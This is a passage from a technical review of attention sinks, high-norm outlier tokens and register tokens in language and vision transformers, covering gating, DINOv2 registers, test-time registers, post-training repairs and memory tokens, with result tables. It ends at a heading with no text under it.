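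They tested this in a gated Qwen model with about 1 billion parameters by holding the attention weights and incoming gradients fixed and recomputing the first token's gradient with and without the gate. The gate reduced the gradient in every layer. They also trained models with the 410-million-parameter Pythia architecture, where the gate lowered attention to the first token from 8.4% to 1.3%, that token's value gradient from 25 times the average to 6 times, and the largest activation from 320 to 67. The same reasoning may explain why a gate on the values shrinks massive activations but leaves the sink, since a closed gate on the sink's value also blocks most of that value's gradient.

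The gate weakens some parts of the attention output more than others. Kim and colleagues broke the output into patterns across the tokens and rescaled each coordinate to cancel uniform shrinking. The patterns most closely tied to the sink kept 74% of their strength after gating, compared with 95% for those least tied to it. The measurements used texts of 512 tokens, so the result may not hold for long ones.

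### Long texts

Qiu and colleagues' long-context results attracted particular interest. They trained their 1.7-billion-parameter models further on texts of 32,000 tokens, then extended the context limit to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that rescales a model's position encoding. The scores below come from RULER, a set of long-context tests.

| Length of text | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| 32K, before YaRN | 79.5 | 79.8 |
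| 4K, after YaRN | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 32K, after YaRN | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 128K, after YaRN | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Before YaRN is applied, the models perform almost equally at 32,000 tokens, so the sink did no visible harm at lengths used in training. The large gap appears only after YaRN changes the position encoding, and it is already present at 32,000 tokens. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a sink depends on finely tuned attention scores, which the change disrupts, while a gate computed from the token's own vector keeps working. This is plausible, but they admit they have no rigorous explanation. The comparison also covers only two kinds of model, which differ in more than their sinks. Testing the shared gate the same way would help, because it improves perplexity but leaves much of the sink.

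Both kinds of fix now appear in released models. According to Su and colleagues, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash has a learned score in each head, like gpt-oss. Kim and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses the output gate. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a 2026 model from Moonshot AI with a million-token context window, also has gated softmax layers.

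Their paper doesn't answer the question in its title. One of its tables lists the work as reporting sink data at a million tokens, but its experiments stop at 768 tokens and use models with about 1 million parameters. Adding a gate lowered the first token's average share of attention from 31.6% to 26.1%, but that share ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across three runs of the ungated model, so the difference could easily be chance. The gates were still mostly open after only 1,500 training steps, with an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' model. This makes the experiment a poor test of gating.

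In a more useful experiment from the same paper, Rizwan and colleagues trained the same ungated model to predict either every token or only the answer to a question at the end of the text. The first token received 31.6% of attention when the model was trained on every token and 4.9% when it was trained only on the answer. The no-op account predicts this difference, because a head needs a way to do nothing only at positions where its output affects the loss. The two models answered about equally well, but their scores of 32% and 33% were not far above the 25% expected from guessing among the answers in the text.

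The sink in Kimi K3 has not yet been measured, and measuring it will be awkward. Of the model's 93 layers, 69 use linear attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size instead of softmax weights over the text, so the first token's share of attention can be measured only in the other 24. Percentages are also misleading across text lengths, because an even share shrinks as the text grows. In the small ungated model, the first token's share fell from 31.6% at 96 tokens to 12.6% at 768, but rose from about 30 times an even share to 97 times. Rizwan and colleagues have published a plan to test the Kimi K3 weights at seven lengths, from 4,000 tokens to a million. They will consider the sink problem solved only if the first token gets less than 5% of the attention at every length.

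## What did register tokens fix in vision transformers?

Vision transformers have no causal mask to single out the first token, so many rely on blank patches of the image instead. Researchers discovered this while investigating a puzzle about two Meta image models, DINO (2021) and DINOv2 (2023), which both learn from unlabeled images.

An attention map shows how strongly the [CLS] token attends to each patch in the last layer. DINO's maps followed the main object so well that LOST, an algorithm that finds objects without labels, was built on its features. DINOv2 was better than DINO at tasks that require a prediction for every pixel, such as estimating depth. But its attention maps had bright spots scattered over the background, and LOST did no better with DINOv2's features than with those of models trained on labels.

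In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced both problems to a small number of abnormal patches. They saw the same bright spots in DeiT-III, which learns from labelled images, and in OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions. DINO was the exception, with clean maps.

### A few patches with very long vectors

The largest DINOv2 model has 1.1 billion parameters and 40 layers. Most of its patches have output vectors with a norm, or length, between 0 and 100, but Darcet and colleagues found that 2.37% have norms above 150. These high-norm patches, or outliers, coincide with the bright spots. In *SINDER*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) measured an average norm of 434 for the outliers and 58 for the other patches across 500 images.

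The outliers separate from the other patches around layer 15, and they appear only after a third of training. Darcet and colleagues trained six model sizes with the DINOv2 method, and only the three largest have outliers. At the start of the network, before attention had mixed information between patches, the patches that later became outliers were unusually similar to their four neighbours, as patches of plain sky or wall are. Outliers were also more common near the edges of images, where photographs mostly show background.

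Size and training time are only part of the cause. OpenCLIP and DeiT-III have outliers at the "Base" size, where DINOv2 has none. DINO's clean maps may partly reflect its size, because the comparison of norms used a Base model for DINO and the largest model for DINOv2. Masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden patches, have no outliers even at the "Large" size. Darcet and colleagues suggest that this is because this training never requires a summary of the whole image. DINO's training does require one, so that can't be the full explanation. They say they could not fully determine which aspects of training produce outliers.

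Bright spots and long vectors coincide in the largest DINOv2 model, but not always in others. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026), a reproduction of the study, found patches in the smaller DINOv2-Large that draw a lot of attention without having an unusually long vector.

### What a linear probe can read from a patch

Darcet and colleagues used *linear probes* to find out what the outliers contain. A probe is a linear model trained to predict some property from a vector, while the network that produced the vector stays fixed.

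The first tests measured how much local information outlier patches retain. A probe identified the exact position of 41.7% of ordinary patches but only 22.8% of outliers, and its average error was 0.79 for ordinary patches and 5.09 for outliers. A second probe, trained to reconstruct a patch's pixels, had an error of 18.4 for ordinary patches and 25.2 for outliers. In the reproduction, the gap in position accuracy was larger, at 45.5% for ordinary patches and 7.6% for outliers. Even there, the average position error for outliers was 7.4, about half of what always guessing the centre of the image would give, so outliers seem to retain rough information about their position.

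The next probes classified the whole image from a single vector. The table gives their accuracy in percent. The Aircraft, Cars and Birds datasets each contain similar-looking classes, such as different models of aeroplane.

| Vector | ImageNet | Aircraft | Cars | Birds | Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 86.0 | 87.3 | 91.5 | 91.3 | 96.9 |
| Ordinary patch | 65.8 | 17.1 | 10.8 | 18.6 | 73.2 |
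| High-norm patch | 69.0 | 79.1 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 97.6 |

A patch of sky contains little information about which aeroplane is in the picture. If a classifier can identify the aeroplane from that patch's final vector 79.1% of the time, the information must have come from other patches through attention. The first token in a language model cannot receive information from other tokens this way.

On ImageNet, the gap between outlier and ordinary patches is only 3.2 points, but Baxevanakis and colleagues, using only images with at least one outlier, got 68.3% for outliers and 50.0% for ordinary patches. Outliers score higher in both cases, though the size of the gap depends on how the probe is set up.

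Darcet and colleagues infer from these results that large, well-trained models learn to recognize redundant patches and reuse them to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. Overwriting a patch of sky loses little information when its neighbours hold nearly the same content.

The probes directly support only the claim about storage. They show that a classifier trained afterwards can read the image's category from an outlier, but not that the network itself does so. [CLS] attends strongly to outliers, but the BERT studies showed that a large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution. A low probe score is also ambiguous, since the information on position may be gone or just harder for a linear model to extract. Removing the outliers' content and measuring the effect would be a better test. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional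 Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, tried something similar, but in DINOv2-Small, a size at which Darcet and colleagues found no outliers.

### Can nearly identical vectors hold different information?

Wang and colleagues concluded the opposite, that outliers contain almost no information about the input, whether local or global. They averaged the outliers in each image, and these averages were only 5.5 degrees apart from one image to another, while patches within a single image were 72.8 degrees apart on average. They could also predict the outliers' direction without an image, by approximating each layer with a matrix, multiplying the matrices together and finding the direction that the product stretches most.

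But two long vectors can differ a lot even when the angle between them is small. Two vectors of length 434 that are 5.5 degrees apart differ by a vector about 42 long, which is almost three quarters of the length of an ordinary patch vector. A difference that large could carry plenty of information about the image.

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, explain how the network could use this difference. They studied the largest DINOv2 model with registers, where one register has a far longer vector than any other token. This register's vectors look almost the same for every image, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989. A few enormous coordinates cause nearly all of this similarity. The normalization step before attention shrinks these coordinates, and the matrices that compute keys and values can ignore them, so the remaining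 coordinates can still carry information about the image. The high similarity is therefore consistent with the probe results, although neither shows how much of the information the network uses.

### Adding tokens for the network to use instead

Darcet and colleagues considered the recycling a problem only because it happened in patches, whose local information was lost as a result. They therefore gave the network a few extra tokens, called registers, to use instead. The Memory Transformer, a language model from 2020, had already used the same mechanism.

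Registers are learned tokens, like [CLS], and are added alongside it after patch embedding and before the first layer. In every layer, the registers and all the other tokens attend to each other. After the last layer, the model discards the registers and keeps only the [CLS] and patch tokens, during both training and inference. The training objective doesn't specify what information the registers should hold.

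Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III with and without registers. The high-norm patches disappeared in all three when registers were added. In DINOv2, the high norms moved to the registers, and so did the information about the image. Without registers, a probe on a high-norm patch classified aircraft with 73.3% accuracy. In a model with one register, a probe on the register reached 71.1%. Ordinary patches hardly changed, and a probe could identify their position with 66.3% accuracy without registers and 65.8% with them.

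These results are stronger evidence for recycling than the first probes because they come from changing the model. When the network has a spare token, it stops overwriting patches and puts similar information in that token.

The researchers also trained DINOv2-Large models with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, and it brought most of the improvement in segmentation and depth estimation. Adding more continued to improve ImageNet classification, but not the other two tasks. Since the spots had already gone, this gain probably comes from the extra working space. Darcet and colleagues settled on four registers, which increase computation by less than 2%, compared with about 6% for 16.

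### One large improvement and several small ones

The next table compares the models with and without four registers. Segmentation labels every pixel with a category, and its score measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the true regions. The object discovery score is the percentage of images in which LOST correctly locates an object. Higher values are better except for the depth error.

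| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (ADE20k) | Depth error (NYUd) | Object discovery (VOC 2007) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 | 38.9 | 0.511 | 11.7 |
| DeiT-III with registers | 84.7 | 39.1 | 0.512 | 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 | 26.6 | 0.702 | 38.8 |
| OpenCLIP with registers | 78.1 | 26.7 | 0.661 | 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 | 46.6 | 0.378 | 35.3 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 84.8 | 47.9 | 0.366 | 55.4 |

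Registers help DINOv2 most in object discovery, where the score rises by 20 points. LOST, the discovery method, depends on how similar patches are to one another, so even a few abnormal patches can distort its results. Segmentation improved by only 1.3 points, probably because only about 2% of patches had lost their local information and most of those showed plain background. Even with registers, DINOv2 scores lower on object discovery than the original DINO, which scores 61.9 on VOC 2007.

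Adding registers to OpenCLIP made object discovery slightly worse on all three datasets that Darcet and colleagues tried, by 1.7 to 3.1 points. They ran LOST on this model's attention value vectors. Judging by eye from a few images, they found that the outliers were visible in the model's keys and queries but not in its values, even without registers, so registers had little to repair. This explains why OpenCLIP's results didn't improve, but not why they got worse. It also suggests that the abnormal part of an outlier's vector affects how much attention the patch gets without affecting what other tokens receive from it.

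Other comparisons also show small or mixed gains. Baxevanakis and colleagues tested Meta's released DINOv2 models and found that registers raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 points at all four sizes. The Small and Base models gained about as much as the largest one, although Darcet and colleagues had found no outliers at those sizes. Removing outliers therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

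Wang and colleagues compared the largest released models with and without registers. Registers raised the segmentation score on ADE20k only from 48.8 to 49.0. With CAUSE, which segments images without labels, registers raised the score from 31.4 to 33.3 on street scenes but lowered it from 55.8 to 48.9 on VOC 2012. Wang and colleagues were testing their own rival fix, so an independent check would be useful.

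### Do clean attention maps explain the output?

Registers make attention maps look much cleaner, but a clean map can still be misleading. With registers, the output of a head at [CLS] has two main parts:

$$o_{\text{CLS}} = \sum_{j \in \text{patches}} A_j v_j + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} A_j v_j .$$

An attention map over the image shows only the weights on the patches, not those on the registers. Lappe and Giese tested how much each group matters in the last layer by setting the attention to either the patches or the registers to zero. In the Small and Base models, the patches alone gave almost the same output as the full model. In the largest model, the registers alone came closer to the full output than the patches alone did. For one image, the patch part had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the full output, so the map showed which patches the head attended to but almost nothing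 about what [CLS] received.

Attention maps can be a poor guide to a model's output even without registers. In the largest DINOv2 model without them, the [CLS] token has nearly reached its final state before the last layer, and the residual stream carries it forward with little new information from the patches. Removing the bright spots from that layer's attention map would not make it reflect the output well.

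### Registers in DINOv3

Registers are now a standard part of Meta's image models. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) used four registers in a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Without registers, high-norm patches reappeared at this size. The researchers compared registers with two other remedies in short training runs of 150,000 steps. One added a learned key and value to attention, and the other added a learned constant vector to attention's output.

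| Remedy | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (ADE20k) | Effect on patch norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 53.2 | High-norm patches in the background |
| Four registers | 86.6 | 53.0 | No high-norm patches |
| Learned key and value | 86.5 | 52.7 | Some high-norm patches remain |
| Learned constant vector | 86.3 | 52.2 | Higher norms overall, no clear outliers |

Registers gave the cleanest patch features, but accuracy barely improved and segmentation was no better than with no remedy. Siméoni and colleagues chose four registers because of the earlier work and didn't test other numbers because each run took so much compute.

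Adding a learned key and value moved the sink off the first token completely in the small language models that Gu and colleagues trained, but some high-norm patches remained in DINOv3. If outliers only gave heads somewhere to put unused attention, a learned key should have replaced them. The result fits the storage account, because a register can also gather information about the image, while a constant key and value can't. The last row of the table complicates this explanation, because a constant vector can't store anything about the image either and still removed the clear outliers.

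Registers left some problems with patch vectors unsolved. During long training runs, DINOv3's segmentation scores began to fall after about 200,000 steps, even though the patch norms stayed stable. The patch vectors had become more similar to [CLS] and to those from unrelated parts of the image. Siméoni and colleagues fixed this with *Gram anchoring*, an extra training objective that keeps the similarities between patch vectors close to those in an earlier version of the model.

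A few coordinates also grew extremely large in every patch. Suppressing them during training made the model worse, but removing them from the trained model had little effect. In language models, massive activations occur at only a few tokens, and removing them from a trained model can be disastrous.

Some later systems keep the registers instead of discarding them. *RegisterBridgeMM* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines ordinary and infrared images to detect objects. It runs a frozen DINOv3 model on each image and lets the registers from one image attend to the patches of the other, which takes much less computation than comparing every pair of patches. Before any training on paired images, three of the four registers had cosine similarities above 0.97 between the two kinds of image, and the fourth had a similarity of about 0.63. The researchers take this to mean that three registers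 hold what the images share. The high similarities alone are weak evidence for that, because Lappe and Giese found an even higher value between registers from completely different images.

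## Does every vision transformer need registers, and must they be trained?

Adding registers the way Darcet and colleagues did means training a model from scratch, which is too expensive for most people who use large released models. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) added a working register to trained models without changing their weights.

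### The neurons behind high-norm patches

Each neuron in a feed-forward block computes one number per token, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number to the residual stream. Jiang and colleagues tracked the length of the longest patch vector through the layers of OpenCLIP-Base, averaging over 1,000 images. The length jumps at the feed-forward block of layer 6, and [CLS] starts attending strongly to patches with long vectors right afterwards. In DINOv2-Large, the jump comes at layer 17. Massive activations in language models also come from a feed-forward block.

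Fewer than 10 neurons in layer 6 are consistently very active at the patch with the highest norm. They are also active at the other high-norm patches and almost nowhere else. Jiang and colleagues call them *register neurons*. To find them, the researchers mark every patch whose final vector has a norm above a threshold, which is 75 for OpenCLIP-Base and 150 for DINOv2-Large. They then average each neuron's activation over the marked patches in many images, using only layers up to about where the high-norm patches appear. They keep the neurons with the highest averages, 10 in OpenCLIP-Base and 45 in DINOv2-Large.

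To test whether these neurons cause the outliers, they took each neuron's highest activation in an image, copied it to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch became an outlier and drew the attention of [CLS], while the original outliers disappeared. They could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. Random neurons did not have this effect, even when given the register neurons' high activations, so the effect must also depend on the vector that a neuron adds. The register neurons they examined add most of their output to the same few coordinates.

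### Moving the outliers to a blank token

Jiang and colleagues then added a token that starts as all zeros and moved the register neurons' activations to it. This *test-time register* became the outlier, and none of the patches remained outliers. The table gives the results for DINOv2-Large. The last row shows how well the attention map of [CLS] overlaps with the labelled object.

| Test | No registers | Four trained registers | One test-time register |
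|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Segmentation (ADE20k) | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Depth error (NYUd) | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| Object discovery (VOC 2007) | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| Attention map overlap | 38.3 | 33.9 | 38.9 |

The first and last columns use the same trained weights, so the rise of almost 22 points in object discovery must come from moving the outliers. This is better evidence than a comparison of two separately trained models, which may differ in other ways. Classification didn't improve, which again suggests that the small gain from trained registers doesn't come from removing outliers. That gain could also be a chance difference between training runs.

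In OpenCLIP-Base, the test-time register raised the attention map overlap from 34.7 to 40.0 but hardly changed segmentation, depth estimation or object discovery. Trained registers had done little for OpenCLIP's object discovery either.

The method also works in a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Jiang and colleagues added a test-time register to the image encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B and discarded it before passing the patches to the language model. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and no single score changed by more than 0.8 points. The language model's attention to the image became easier to interpret because it no longer concentrated on outlier patches.

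Another experiment confirms that a patch loses its original content when it becomes an outlier. CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-caption model, can mislabel an object if someone writes a misleading word on it. This attack worked on 50.5% of images in a test set of about 1,000. When Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the written word, the attack worked on only 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the word.

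### Where the untrained register falls short

A few neurons determine where the outliers form, but this doesn't explain why training produces such neurons. Jiang and colleagues also note that they did not study what attention layers or position encodings contribute.

Removing the outliers by setting the register neurons to zero everywhere lowered OpenCLIP-Base's zero-shot ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. Adding a constant key and value to each head, averaged from the test-time register over 1,000 images, restored accuracy to 71.3% without any high-norm tokens. For this task, the heads seem to need an extra key and value, but these can be the same for every image.

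Trained registers probably do more than hold large activations. Jiang and colleagues merged DINOv2-Large's four trained registers into one token by keeping the largest value in each coordinate. The update that other tokens received then had a cosine similarity of only 0.834 with the original. Splitting the register neurons among five test-time registers changed the update much less, with a cosine similarity of 0.985 to the update from a single test-time register.

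The method requires no training, but it needs a length threshold and a range of layers suited to each model. It also can't find artifacts whose vectors aren't unusually long.

### Which findings hold in other models?

Baxevanakis and colleagues tested Darcet and colleagues' claims on released models from four families: DINO and DINOv2, which learn without labels; DeiT-III, which learns from labels; and OpenCLIP, which learns from captions. They also included Swin and PVT, two *hierarchical* transformers, which merge patches into coarser grids as the image passes through the network. Only DINOv2 had released versions with registers, so they could test the effect of registers only on that family.

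They labelled the longest 2% of patch vectors in each model as outliers. This is close to the 2.37% that exceed Darcet and colleagues' fixed threshold of 150 in the largest DINOv2 model. But a percentile cutoff labels 2% of patches as outliers in any model, whether or not their vectors are unusually long. The vector lengths in DINOv2-Base form a single narrow, symmetric peak. If they follow a normal distribution, the top 2% starts only about two standard deviations above the average, so these patches are the upper end of ordinary variation.

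If a model has too many outliers, the cutoff misses some. For example, if 10% of patches are true outliers, the cutoff labels only a fifth of them. The rest make up about 8% of the supposedly ordinary group, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

A fixed threshold avoids these problems but doesn't transfer between models. Most patch vectors in DeiT-III-Small have lengths between 200 and 900, so a threshold of 150 would label nearly all of them as outliers. The shape of the length distribution is a better guide. OpenCLIP-Base has a separate cluster of long vectors and clear artifacts, while DeiT-III-Small has one peak with a long tail and looks noisy rather than spotted.

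The next table compares the accuracy, in percent, of linear probes on ordinary patches and on the longest 2%. The probes predict the image's category or the patch's position.

| Model | Category, ordinary | Category, longest 2% | Position, ordinary | Position, longest 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 55.6 | 57.0 | 28.1 | 19.2 |
| DINOv2, largest | 50.0 | 68.3 | 45.5 | 7.6 |
| DeiT-III-Medium | 69.2 | 79.0 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
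| OpenCLIP-Base | 59.2 | 69.5 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| Swin-Small | 74.1 | 76.2 | 19.4 | 13.4 |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3 | 63.5 | 37.8 | 100.0 |

DINOv2-Small has no real outliers, so its results show the effect of the cutoff alone. Its highest-norm patches are barely better at predicting the image's category, while those of the largest DINOv2 model, DeiT-III-Medium and OpenCLIP-Base are 10 to 18 points better. The claim that outliers hold information about the whole image therefore extends to these three models. Their outliers also tend to occur where neighbouring patches look alike.

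The evidence that outliers lose local information is weaker. A patch's pixels were harder to reconstruct from the longest vectors in all four non-hierarchical models, but those models include DINOv2-Small. Position accuracy in DINOv2-Small also drops by 9 points, so a modest drop doesn't prove that a model has recycled the patch. For DeiT-III-Medium and OpenCLIP-Base, the position probe hardly works on either group, and which group does better depends on whether you measure accuracy or average error.

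The claim fails in PVT-b2, where the patches with the longest vectors are worse at predicting the category but perfect at predicting position. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute the perfect score to PVT's convolutions, which preserve spatial information, but ordinary patches in the same network reach only 37.8%. PVT-b2 ends with a 7 by 7 grid of patches, so the longest 2% is about one patch per image. If the longest vector is always in the same cell, a probe can score perfectly by always predicting that cell.

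Some patches in DINOv2-Large draw a lot of attention without having long final vectors, possibly because those vectors are measured after the last layer. Jiang and colleagues found that the longest vectors in this model shrink in that layer, so they looked for outliers one layer earlier. A patch could therefore enter the last attention block with a long vector and leave the layer with one of ordinary length.

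Registers removed the artifacts from DINOv2's attention maps. But when a classifier received the registers as well as [CLS] and the average patch vector, its accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points at each of the three sizes tested. Registers therefore seem to hold little information about the image's category that the other vectors lack.

### Repairing a model after training

Other methods repair a trained model with a small amount of extra training. SINDER, by Haoqi Wang and colleagues, uses the outlier direction they had predicted from DINOv2's weights. It marks a patch as defective if the patch's alignment with that direction is more than four standard deviations from the average. Unlike a percentile cutoff, this rule doesn't have to mark any patches. Training then pulls each defective patch towards a weighted average of its neighbours.

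SINDER adjusts only the singular values of the weight matrices, which determine how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. It does not change the query and key matrices, and it adjusts only the ten layers before the first defective one. When Wang and colleagues removed these limits and trained the biases too, nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet fell from 83.5% to 6.6%.

The repair took about six hours on one GPU with 30,000 images. It raised the largest DINOv2 model's segmentation score on ADE20k from 48.8 to 51.1, whereas trained registers had hardly changed it. Depth error fell from 0.370 to 0.337 with a linear decoder but rose slightly with a more complex one. ImageNet accuracy was 86.3%, below the 87.1% with trained registers. The method succeeded on DINOv2, the only model family tested.

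Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, attribute artifacts to the positional embeddings, which encode where each patch is in the image. The artifacts they study appear even when the input is all zeros, stay in roughly the same places from one video frame to the next, and are absent from a DINOv2 model trained without positional embeddings. This is probably a separate problem from the one that registers solve. They mostly used Base-size models, where DINOv2 has no high-norm patches, and they note that these artifacts are hard to identify by their norm. They also found weak artifacts in DINOv2 models with registers.

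Denoising Vision Transformers treats a model's output as the sum of a part that depends on the image, a part that depends only on position, and a remainder. It compares many crops and flips of each training image, assigning what moves with the image content to the first part and what stays at the same grid position to the second. It then trains a single extra transformer block to produce the cleaned output directly.

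Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, clean the features more simply. They shift and flip an image to make ten versions, run a frozen copy of the model on each, move the resulting features back into place and average them. Artifacts don't move with the image content, so averaging weakens them. A second copy of the model, with 16 added registers, learns to produce the average from a single image. Training changes only the registers, the positional and patch embeddings, and the last attention layer.

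The table gives their comparison of the two methods on Base-size models.

| Model | Repair | Segmentation (VOC) | Segmentation (ADE20k) | Depth error (NYUd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | None | 84.1 | 47.8 | 0.457 |
| DINOv2 | Denoising block | 85.4 | 48.9 | 0.433 |
| DINOv2 | Self-distilled registers | 84.9 | 48.7 | 0.431 |
| OpenCLIP | None | 71.3 | 37.7 | 0.685 |
| OpenCLIP | Denoising block | 71.0 | 36.7 | 0.681 |
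| OpenCLIP | Self-distilled registers | 73.3 | 39.3 | 0.678 |

The denoising block works well on DINOv2 but not on OpenCLIP, probably because OpenCLIP's artifacts aren't tied to fixed positions. Self-distillation improves both models. Neither trained nor test-time registers improved OpenCLIP's segmentation much, so part of the gain from self-distillation may come from learning the averaged features rather than from the registers.

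Chen and colleagues also report that artifacts in OpenCLIP and the original CLIP have shorter vectors than their neighbours, which seems to contradict the other studies. The difference may again come from where the vectors were measured. For CLIP, Chen and colleagues mostly used the value vectors of the last attention layer as features, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the same OpenCLIP-Base patches can have short value vectors but long final vectors.

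### High-norm patches without attention

Vision Mamba replaces attention with a *state-space layer*, which reads the patches one after another and keeps a running summary $h_t$:

$$h_t = \bar A\,h_{t-1} + \bar B\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,h_t + D\,x_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is the current patch and $y_t$ is the output, and the layer computes most of the coefficients from the patch. The model reads the sequence in both directions and averages the results. It has no softmax, so its weights don't have to sum to one.

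Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Mamba®* that high-norm background patches also appear in Vision Mamba, even in the Tiny model, and cover more of the background than in vision transformers. Their average norm exceeds 4,000 by layer 23. In the Base model, classifying ImageNet images from the average of the 5% of patch vectors with the highest norms gave 81.0% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for all patches and 79.3% for the 80% with the lowest norms.

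Feng Wang and colleagues added 12 registers, which made the feature maps cleaner and reduced the number of outliers. In a transformer, every token can attend to a register wherever the register is, but a state-space layer passes information along the sequence, so the registers' position matters. Accuracy was 81.8% for the ordinary model, 82.1% with all the registers at the start, 82.6% with them in the middle and 82.9% with them evenly spaced.

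Most of this gain depends on using the registers for the final prediction. When the classifier used only one of the 12 evenly spaced registers, accuracy was 81.7%, no better than without registers. Cleaner patches alone therefore didn't improve classification in this case. Moving the outliers in DINOv2-Large didn't improve it either.

VMamba, another state-space vision model, shows that long background vectors need not be recycled patches. Yu and Park (2026), in *Norm or Direction?*, found that the vector lengths in VMamba's final block form one smooth peak, with no separate group of outliers. A classifier did better when it used more of the patches, not just those with the longest vectors. The long background vectors remained when Yu and Park retrained the model without its state-space scan, so the scan isn't the only cause.

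### What decides whether a model forms them?

In some model families, whether a model has high-norm patches depends on its size. Only the three largest of six DINOv2 models have them, and in PVT only the smallest model lacks a separate group of them. But no single size threshold applies across families. OpenCLIP-Base has at least as many high-norm patches as the much larger OpenCLIP-Huge, and even the Tiny version of Vision Mamba has them.

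There is less evidence on training length. Darcet and colleagues saw outliers appear a third of the way through training the largest DINOv2 model. Baxevanakis and colleagues used finished models, so they couldn't check whether outliers develop the same way during training in other model families.

The training objective probably matters too. Small models trained with labels or captions can have outliers, while DINOv2-Small and DINOv2-Base don't. DINOv2 is trained partly to predict the content of hidden patches, which rewards preserving local information. This may prevent outliers in the smaller models, but it doesn't in the largest one. These families also differ in their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the objective.

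The best evidence about the role of architecture comes from changing one part of a model and retraining it, such as adding registers to DINOv2 or removing the scan from VMamba. High-norm patches also form in Vision Mamba, which has no softmax attention, so the requirement that attention weights sum to one can't be their only cause.

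## Do added memory tokens help language transformers?

Language researchers added tokens like registers three years before Darcet and colleagues did so in image models, but for a different reason. An ordinary transformer keeps information about a whole text in the same vectors that represent its individual words. In *Memory Transformer*, Burtsev, Peganov and colleagues (2020) suspected that this makes the global information hard to access, so they added learned memory tokens as a separate place to store it.

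The main test was German-to-English translation with a two-part transformer. The encoder processes the German sentence, and the decoder writes the English one while attending to the encoder's output. The memory tokens went into the encoder, which has no causal mask, so they could gather information from every German word.

### Three ways to add memory

The simplest variant puts memory tokens in front of the sentence and treats them like any other token. Words can attend to both the memory tokens and each other.

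The second variant adds a *memory controller*, a separate set of attention and feed-forward weights that updates only the memory tokens. One version has different controller weights in each layer, and another shares the same weights across all layers.

The third variant is a *bottleneck*, in which words can't attend to each other at all. Each layer first updates the memory $M$ from both the memory and the words $X$, and then updates the words from the memory alone:

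$$M' = \mathrm{Attn}(M;\,[M, X]), \qquad X' = \mathrm{Attn}(X;\,M') .$$

The first argument supplies the queries and the second supplies the keys and values. The formula leaves out normalization, the feed-forward blocks and the addition to the residual stream. One word can affect another only through the memory tokens.

The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one. Higher is better. The small model has 4 encoder layers and vectors of 128 numbers, and the larger one has 6 layers and vectors of 512.

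| Variant | Memory tokens | BLEU, small model | BLEU, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 | 19.01 | 24.65 |
| Plain memory tokens | 5 | 19.17 | – |
| Plain memory tokens | 10 | 19.15 | 25.07 |
| Plain memory tokens | 20 | 19.14 | 25.58 |
| Controller, different in each layer | 20 | – | 24.13 |
| Controller, shared by all layers | 20 | – | 25.73 |
| Bottleneck | 10 | 11.20 | – |
| Bottleneck | 20 | 10.41 | – |
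| Bottleneck, words never updated | 20 | 16.45 | – |

Plain memory tokens improved the larger model by up to 0.93 points. The small model gained at most 0.16 points, and the gain didn't grow with the number of tokens. Each score is an average over three runs with no measure of spread, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The shared controller scored highest, but only 0.15 points above plain tokens. The controller with different weights in each layer scored below the model without memory despite having more parameters, so extra parameters alone don't explain the gains.

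The bottleneck did far worse than the other variants. A shortage of memory tokens doesn't seem to be the cause, since 10 tokens did better than 20 and also learned faster. Burtsev and colleagues therefore mainly blame the difficulty of training, because the bottleneck doubles the number of encoder layers. Their last experiment supports this, as leaving out the step that updates the words raised the score from 10.41 to 16.45. However, the decoder could still read the original word embeddings in that version, so the memory didn't have to hold everything.

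Gains on other tasks were small or inconsistent. Adding 20 memory tokens to Transformer-XL, a language model that caches vectors from earlier text, lowered its perplexity from 24.09 to 23.95. Adding memory tokens to BERT during fine-tuning improved 6 of 9 scores on a set of language tests, but only if we pick the best of five memory setups for each score. Picking the best of five favours the models with memory even if the tokens have no effect.

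### Does the network use the memory?

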